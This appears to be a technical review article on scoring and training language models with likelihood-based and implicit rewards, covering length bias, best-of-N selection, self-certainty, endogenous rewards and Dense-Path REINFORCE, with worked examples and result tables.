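*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a small length bias that mattered only in training. The reward comes from a critic, a model that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Across 16,384 answers, the critic's mean score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for answers that reached the length limit. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the link between score and length reflected correctness. The remaining bias favoured short answers, and training without a correction shortened responses by 35.2%. With three increasingly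 strong corrections, training changed response length by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%.

### Falling accuracy on code

Askell and colleagues tested selection by ranking up to 100 versions of each Python function. They found that as the number of versions grew, the accuracy of some preference models stopped rising or fell, and they call this a robustness failure of preference modelling. With a perfect ranking, accuracy could not fall, because each extra version is another chance of a correct one.

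If acc@k falls as k approaches 100, the highest-scoring functions were wrong more often than those slightly below them. This is because the top-ranked of the 100 samples determines the result in only 10% of the possible groups when k is 10, but determines the whole result when k is 100, since there is only one group.

### Recognising human text

Askell and colleagues trained a discriminator to recognise human text. It ranked Lambada answers worse than plain log-probabilities did and was also less robust when used to select samples. A third of its training passages were entirely human, a third began with human text that a 13-billion-parameter language model continued, and a third came entirely from that model. To rank 100 samples for a prompt, the researchers averaged the discriminator's predictions over each sample's tokens.

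As on Lambada, the remedy is to multiply the model's probability by D / (1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score. If D is 0.8, the factor is 4, so a token with a model probability of 0.05 gets a combined probability of 0.20.

The formula needs an accurate discriminator. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.40, an ideal D can't exceed 0.71, because a higher value would imply that people use the token more than 100% of the time. A trained discriminator can go above this limit. Small errors also add up over long texts. If D is 0.55 where it should be 0.50, the log-probability rises by 0.2 nats per token, or 20 nats over 100 tokens.

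Accumulated error is not a serious problem for Lambada answers because they are only one word long, but their position may be a problem. Larger discriminators were more accurate overall but less accurate immediately after the switch from human to machine text, which is where a sampled Lambada answer appears.

### The most probable output

Selecting outputs by likelihood can also fail even when the imitation model is perfectly trained, because its most probable output can be nothing like a typical training example.

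For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of −67. Ranking by likelihood would put the 100 heads first, although nobody would see that result in practice. Most samples contain close to 60 heads only because there are so many such sequences.

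Summed log-probability can also rank an empty reply above a good one. If a model ends its answer immediately once in a thousand times, the empty reply has a log-probability of −6.9. A good 100-token answer with a probability of 0.8 at every token has a log-probability of −22.3, so it ranks lower even if nearly all of the model's replies are good. Short, generic replies have a similar advantage because they fit many prompts and leave little room for different wording.

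Averaging over tokens removes the empty reply's advantage but can favor repetition. Suppose a model writes a 20-token sentence that averages −1.0 per token, then repeats it nine times. The repeats average −0.05 per token because they are easy to predict, so the whole text averages about −0.15, which is higher than the good answer's −0.22.

A group of four samples will rarely include such an output. Larger groups include one more often, and a search for the most probable text will tend to find one. Selecting by likelihood should therefore help at first, then help less or do harm as the number of samples grows.

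### Choosing from up to 64 answers

In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. They sampled 64 answers to each problem in LiveBench-Math, a mathematics test published after the model's release, and used different scores to pick the best of the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. One score was negative perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as mean log-probability. Selecting by this score gave better answers from small groups, but accuracy levelled off or declined beyond 16 samples.

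They had removed responses from which they could not extract an answer, so empty and unfinished replies don't explain the decline. Length may have contributed, since longer responses tended to have lower perplexity. This fits the finding in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* that later tokens get higher log-probabilities.

When Kang and colleagues kept responses that gave no answer on a harder part of the MATH dataset, selecting by perplexity disproportionately favoured them. These responses often came from repetition, stopping early or very long reasoning that ignored the instructions. Kang and colleagues connect this to a 2020 finding by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues that as perplexity falls, text quality improves up to a point and then drops sharply.

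Their alternative, self-certainty, uses the model's whole distribution at each position instead of only the probability of the token it wrote. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of M tokens,

C(y) = −(1 / nM) Σₜ Σᵥ ln [M × P(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

where t runs over positions and v over the vocabulary. The score is zero if every token is equally likely, and it grows as the distribution becomes more concentrated. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43 at that position, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. In Kang and colleagues' tests, self-certainty depended little on response length and was the only score that kept improving up to 64 samples.

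The table compares it with majority voting and with taking the first response that has an answer, neither of which needs a score. The larger group has 32 samples for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the other tests.

| Test | First answer | Self-certainty, 8 samples | Self-certainty, larger group | Majority vote, 8 samples | Majority vote, larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7% | 20.9% | 22.0% | 22.5% | 26.3% |
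| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 82.1% | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.1% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code outputs) | 42.9% | 45.4% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 50.4% |

Self-certainty clearly beats taking the first answer, but majority voting does better still on every test and gains more from extra samples. Voting doesn't work for tasks such as writing code, where samples rarely match. On one such test, self-certainty did better than always choosing the most probable next token, and improved with more samples.

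One of their voting experiments shows the harm of selecting extreme scores. They grouped the MATH samples by final answer and chose the answer with the highest average self-certainty. Accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64, well below the 49.1% from taking the first answer. A larger group contains more wrong answers that occur only once or twice, and some of these are likely to have a very high average by chance. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them raised accuracy to 63.5% with 64 samples, because a sum favours answers that occur often. That is almost the same as majority voting. Their best method, which weights votes by self-certainty rank, reached only 64.1%, so the confidence score adds very little to counting votes.

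### Subtracting a reference from a model's own samples

Subtracting a reference model's log-probability removes some of the effect of common wording, but when a developer ranks samples from the fine-tuned model itself, it also tends to give longer samples higher scores, whatever their quality. On these samples, the average difference per token between the two models' log-probabilities is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model's predictions from the reference's, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length. If the average difference is 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer scores 20 nats on average and a 4,000-token answer scores 80.

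*LaSeR* (2025) shows this on 32 solutions to one competition problem, written by the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and scored with Qwen2.5-7B as the reference. In every solution, the score rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions generally ended with higher scores. Incorrect solutions tend to be longer than correct ones in such tasks, so *LaSeR* concludes that the score is unreliable for choosing between them. The test covers only one problem, but the argument about KL divergence gives a reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

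*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports similar results for models trained with DPO. Their implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on pairs like those in training, but substantially on the trained models' own samples. Length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the reward in 11 of 12 settings, even after training with a length penalty. The paper also reports that, on summaries of Reddit posts, response length increased sharply when beam search kept more than five of the best partial outputs at each step.

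A test on ordinary preference pairs could miss this bias because other models or people wrote the responses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, mentions one remedy, DICE, which adds a length penalty to the implicit reward. The penalty needs tuning because the right strength depends on how much of the relation between length and score reflects quality.

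### When log-likelihood equals reward

Some researchers argue that an imitation model's likelihood can be a real reward, despite these problems. They draw on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. This approach needs only demonstrations, whereas the implicit reward models in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* learned from labelled pairs.

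The argument assumes that people who write demonstrations choose better outputs exponentially more often. If R(x, y) is the reward of output y for prompt x, then

P(y | x) = exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A perfectly trained imitation model reproduces these probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

ln P(y | x) = R(x, y) − ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so ranking the outputs by log-likelihood gives exactly the same order as ranking them by reward. If three outputs have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, each 1.41 below the reward.

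The result holds only if more frequent outputs are also better. In the earlier three-output example, the mediocre output *a* was the most common, so the same calculation would give it a reward 0.51 higher than that of the best output, *b*.

Human demonstrations can violate the assumption too, because people use familiar phrases partly out of habit and not only because they are good. If writers think of candidate outputs with frequency μ(y) and then choose among many of them in proportion to exp(R), the log-likelihood becomes R(x, y) + ln μ(y) plus a constant. The recovered reward then includes habit through the ln μ(y) term. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference that matches μ(y) would remove this term, as in the derivation for preference pairs.

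### A reward for every token

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to individual tokens. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, a 2021 method for recovering rewards from demonstrations.

Let s be the text so far and a the next token. A language model computes a raw score Q(s, a) for every token and converts these scores into probabilities:

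ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a′)

with the sum running over all tokens a′. In inverse soft Q-learning, Q(s, a) stands for the token's immediate reward r(s, a) plus the value V(s′) of the text s′ that results from adding it. Substituting this gives

ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Adding these equations over a whole output cancels all the intermediate values. With the value of a finished text set to zero, what remains is

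ln P(y | x) = Σ r(s, a) − V(x)

This is the earlier result with V(x) in place of ln Z(x). The equivalence holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the method adds no penalty on the size of rewards.

The mathematics is sound, but it only shows that some reward function explains the demonstrations. Such a function exists for almost any set of probabilities, including those of a model trained on poor answers. The probabilities also don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens. Adding 5 to every raw score at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves 5 units of reward from the previous token to the current one.

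### A chat model as a reward model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument a few months earlier in *Generalist Reward Models*. They compute a reward, which they call endogenous, from a language model's raw scores without further training. For a whole response, this reward equals the log-likelihood plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark for picking the better of two responses.

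| Scorer | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward, trained | 71.2% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 87.5% | 69.5% |
| Same Qwen model, probability of a "yes" verdict | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 64.6% |

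The endogenous reward, which uses no preference data, scored 0.1 points higher on average than the best trained reward model, a lead too small to mean much. It led by a large margin on chat but trailed both trained models in mathematics and code. The trained models' four domain scores average to their reported totals, but the endogenous reward's average to 71.5%, not its reported total, so the totals may not be calculated in the same way. On the hardest pairs, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

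The scorer in this test also differs from a simple likelihood because Li, Xu and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. The weight fell by 7% per token until it reached 3%, so the first 49 tokens of a 300-token response carry about 65% of the total weight. With this weighting, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the score depends on the arbitrary level of the raw scores as well as on the probabilities. The team's other experiments used a 5% reduction per token and no minimum. The theory concerns the unweighted sum, but the paper gives no result for it.

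Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a chat model, and developers usually train such models on preferences as well as demonstrations. Its score may therefore reflect comparisons that somebody else collected. A test on a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations would provide better evidence about imitation learning.

Instructions in the prompt changed the score. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model a prompt describing what academic readers want, it predicted academic preferences correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% when the prompt was about business. A scalar preference model needs new training data to change its standard this way. On a separate benchmark with many kinds of user preference, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, and asking the same model to compare the two responses gave 56.9%.

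The guarantee for ranking is too loose to show whether likelihood scores rank responses reliably. With a scaling factor of 1, it bounds the error in a predicted preference probability by half the response length in tokens times the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a 200-token response and an error of 0.01 nats, the bound is 1, which is already the largest error a probability can have. The guarantee also assumes that how often demonstrators give a response reflects its true reward.

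### Training a model on its own likelihood

Using plain log-likelihood as the reward makes a model favour outputs it already considers likely. Suppose reinforcement learning starts from an imitation model π, uses ln π(y) as the reward, and penalises the KL divergence from π with weight β. The solution from the derivation of DPO becomes

π_new(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

In the three-output example, π is 0.60 for *a*, 0.36 for *b* and 0.04 for *c*. With β = 1, training changes these probabilities to 0.73, 0.26 and 0.003. With β = 0.1, the probability of *a* rises to 0.996. Training has made the mediocre answer almost certain without using any information about quality.

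This can still help when a model's likely answers are often correct. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own endogenous reward and raised its average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 33.0% to 38.8%. On the AIME 2024 competition, the gain was only 1.4 points. In their example, the original model starts writing Python code and never answers the question, while the trained model gives a short, correct solution. Much of the gain could come from avoiding such failures. The researchers sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6, which moderately favours probable tokens. Sampling the original model at a lower temperature would help show whether it needed further training.

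They argue that reinforcement learning makes errors accumulate less over a long output. Their bound on the loss in quality grows with the square of the output's length for imitation, but only linearly with length after reinforcement learning. They also point out that the procedure works only once, because a second round would recover a reward for which the model is already optimal.

### Dense-Path REINFORCE

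Li, Vu and colleagues avoid plain log-likelihood as a reward because it favours short outputs. They prove that, where the end token is at least as probable as any other, continuing can only lower the expected sum. They therefore subtract the log-probability from an earlier version of the same model:

r(s, a) = ln π_final(a | s) − ln π_half(a | s)

Here π_half is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable.

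An altered solution to a problem about overtime pay shows how this can locate a mistake. A worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for another five. The altered solution multiplies by 2.2 instead of 1.2 and reaches $510 instead of $460. The first digit of the wrong multiplier got a low reward, while most other tokens kept about the same reward as in the correct solution. This single example doesn't establish how often the score finds errors.

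Their training method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, has these steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations and save the halfway checkpoint.
2. Make a copy of the final model to train further, and keep the final model and the checkpoint fixed.
3. Have the copy write a response to each prompt in a batch.
4. Compute the reward of every token from the two fixed models.
5. For each token, add up the rewards from that token to the end of the response.
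6. Change the copy so that tokens with high totals become more probable and those with low totals less probable, then repeat from step 3.

If three tokens have rewards of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, their totals are −0.2, −0.4 and 0.1. The first token has a positive reward but a negative total because it led to a poor second token.

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations and reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning. They then used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models with the fine-tuned ones on three sets of prompts, where a 50% win rate means no improvement. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10. Each table cell gives the result with the checkpoint subtracted, then the result without it.

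| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | LIMA win rate | MT-Bench (fine-tuned model's score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% / 49.8% | 62.5% / 46.4% | 62.7% / 46.0% | 6.01 / 5.67 (5.74) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% / 46.6% | 55.2% / 44.9% | 59.8% / 45.7% | 7.29 / 6.59 (6.83) |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% / 44.5% | 60.7% / 40.3% | 59.3% / 42.7% | 5.65 / 5.14 (5.23) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% / 50.6% | 58.9% / 48.1% | 66.8% / 48.8% | 5.54 / 5.26 (5.32) |

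Subtracting the checkpoint's log-likelihood from the other imitation model's gave a useful reward in these experiments, with an average win rate of 61%. Without the subtraction, the imitation model's log-likelihood was a harmful reward. The win rate was below 50% in 11 of 12 comparisons, and every MT-Bench score was lower than before reinforcement learning.

Giving each token its own reward also helped. A version that applied the whole response's reward only at the end had lower win rates in every comparison, and on Mistral-7B it did slightly worse than the fine-tuned model. Adding the value terms V(s) − V(s′) back into the reward lowered win rates by 1.8 to 8.9 points, although in theory they don't change which behaviour is best. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to noisy values.

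They also found that giving later tokens less weight reduced win rates for all four models. Li, Xu and colleagues, however, gave later tokens less weight both when ranking responses and in their own reinforcement learning. The two groups used different models and tasks, so both choices may have suited their own experiments, but neither choice follows from the theory the groups share.

The theory doesn't explain why the halfway checkpoint worked best, either. If the subtracted model matched the base frequencies in the three-output example, the same calculation with β = 1 would give 0.48 for *a*, 0.52 for *b* and 0.006 for *c*, which would rank the best output first. But a halfway checkpoint has already learned much of what the demonstrations teach, so it doesn't estimate base frequency. Li, Vu and colleagues suggest that an early checkpoint inflates the rewards and a late one leaves too little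 difference to measure.

Subtracting the checkpoint may also replace a preference for short outputs with one for long ones. At the start of reinforcement learning, the copy is identical to the final fine-tuned model, so the average reward per token is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. Each extra token then adds to the expected total reward, as it did in the *LaSeR* example. If GPT-4o favours longer responses, some of the 61% win rate could come from length. Comparing responses of equal length would separate this effect from any improvement in the answers.
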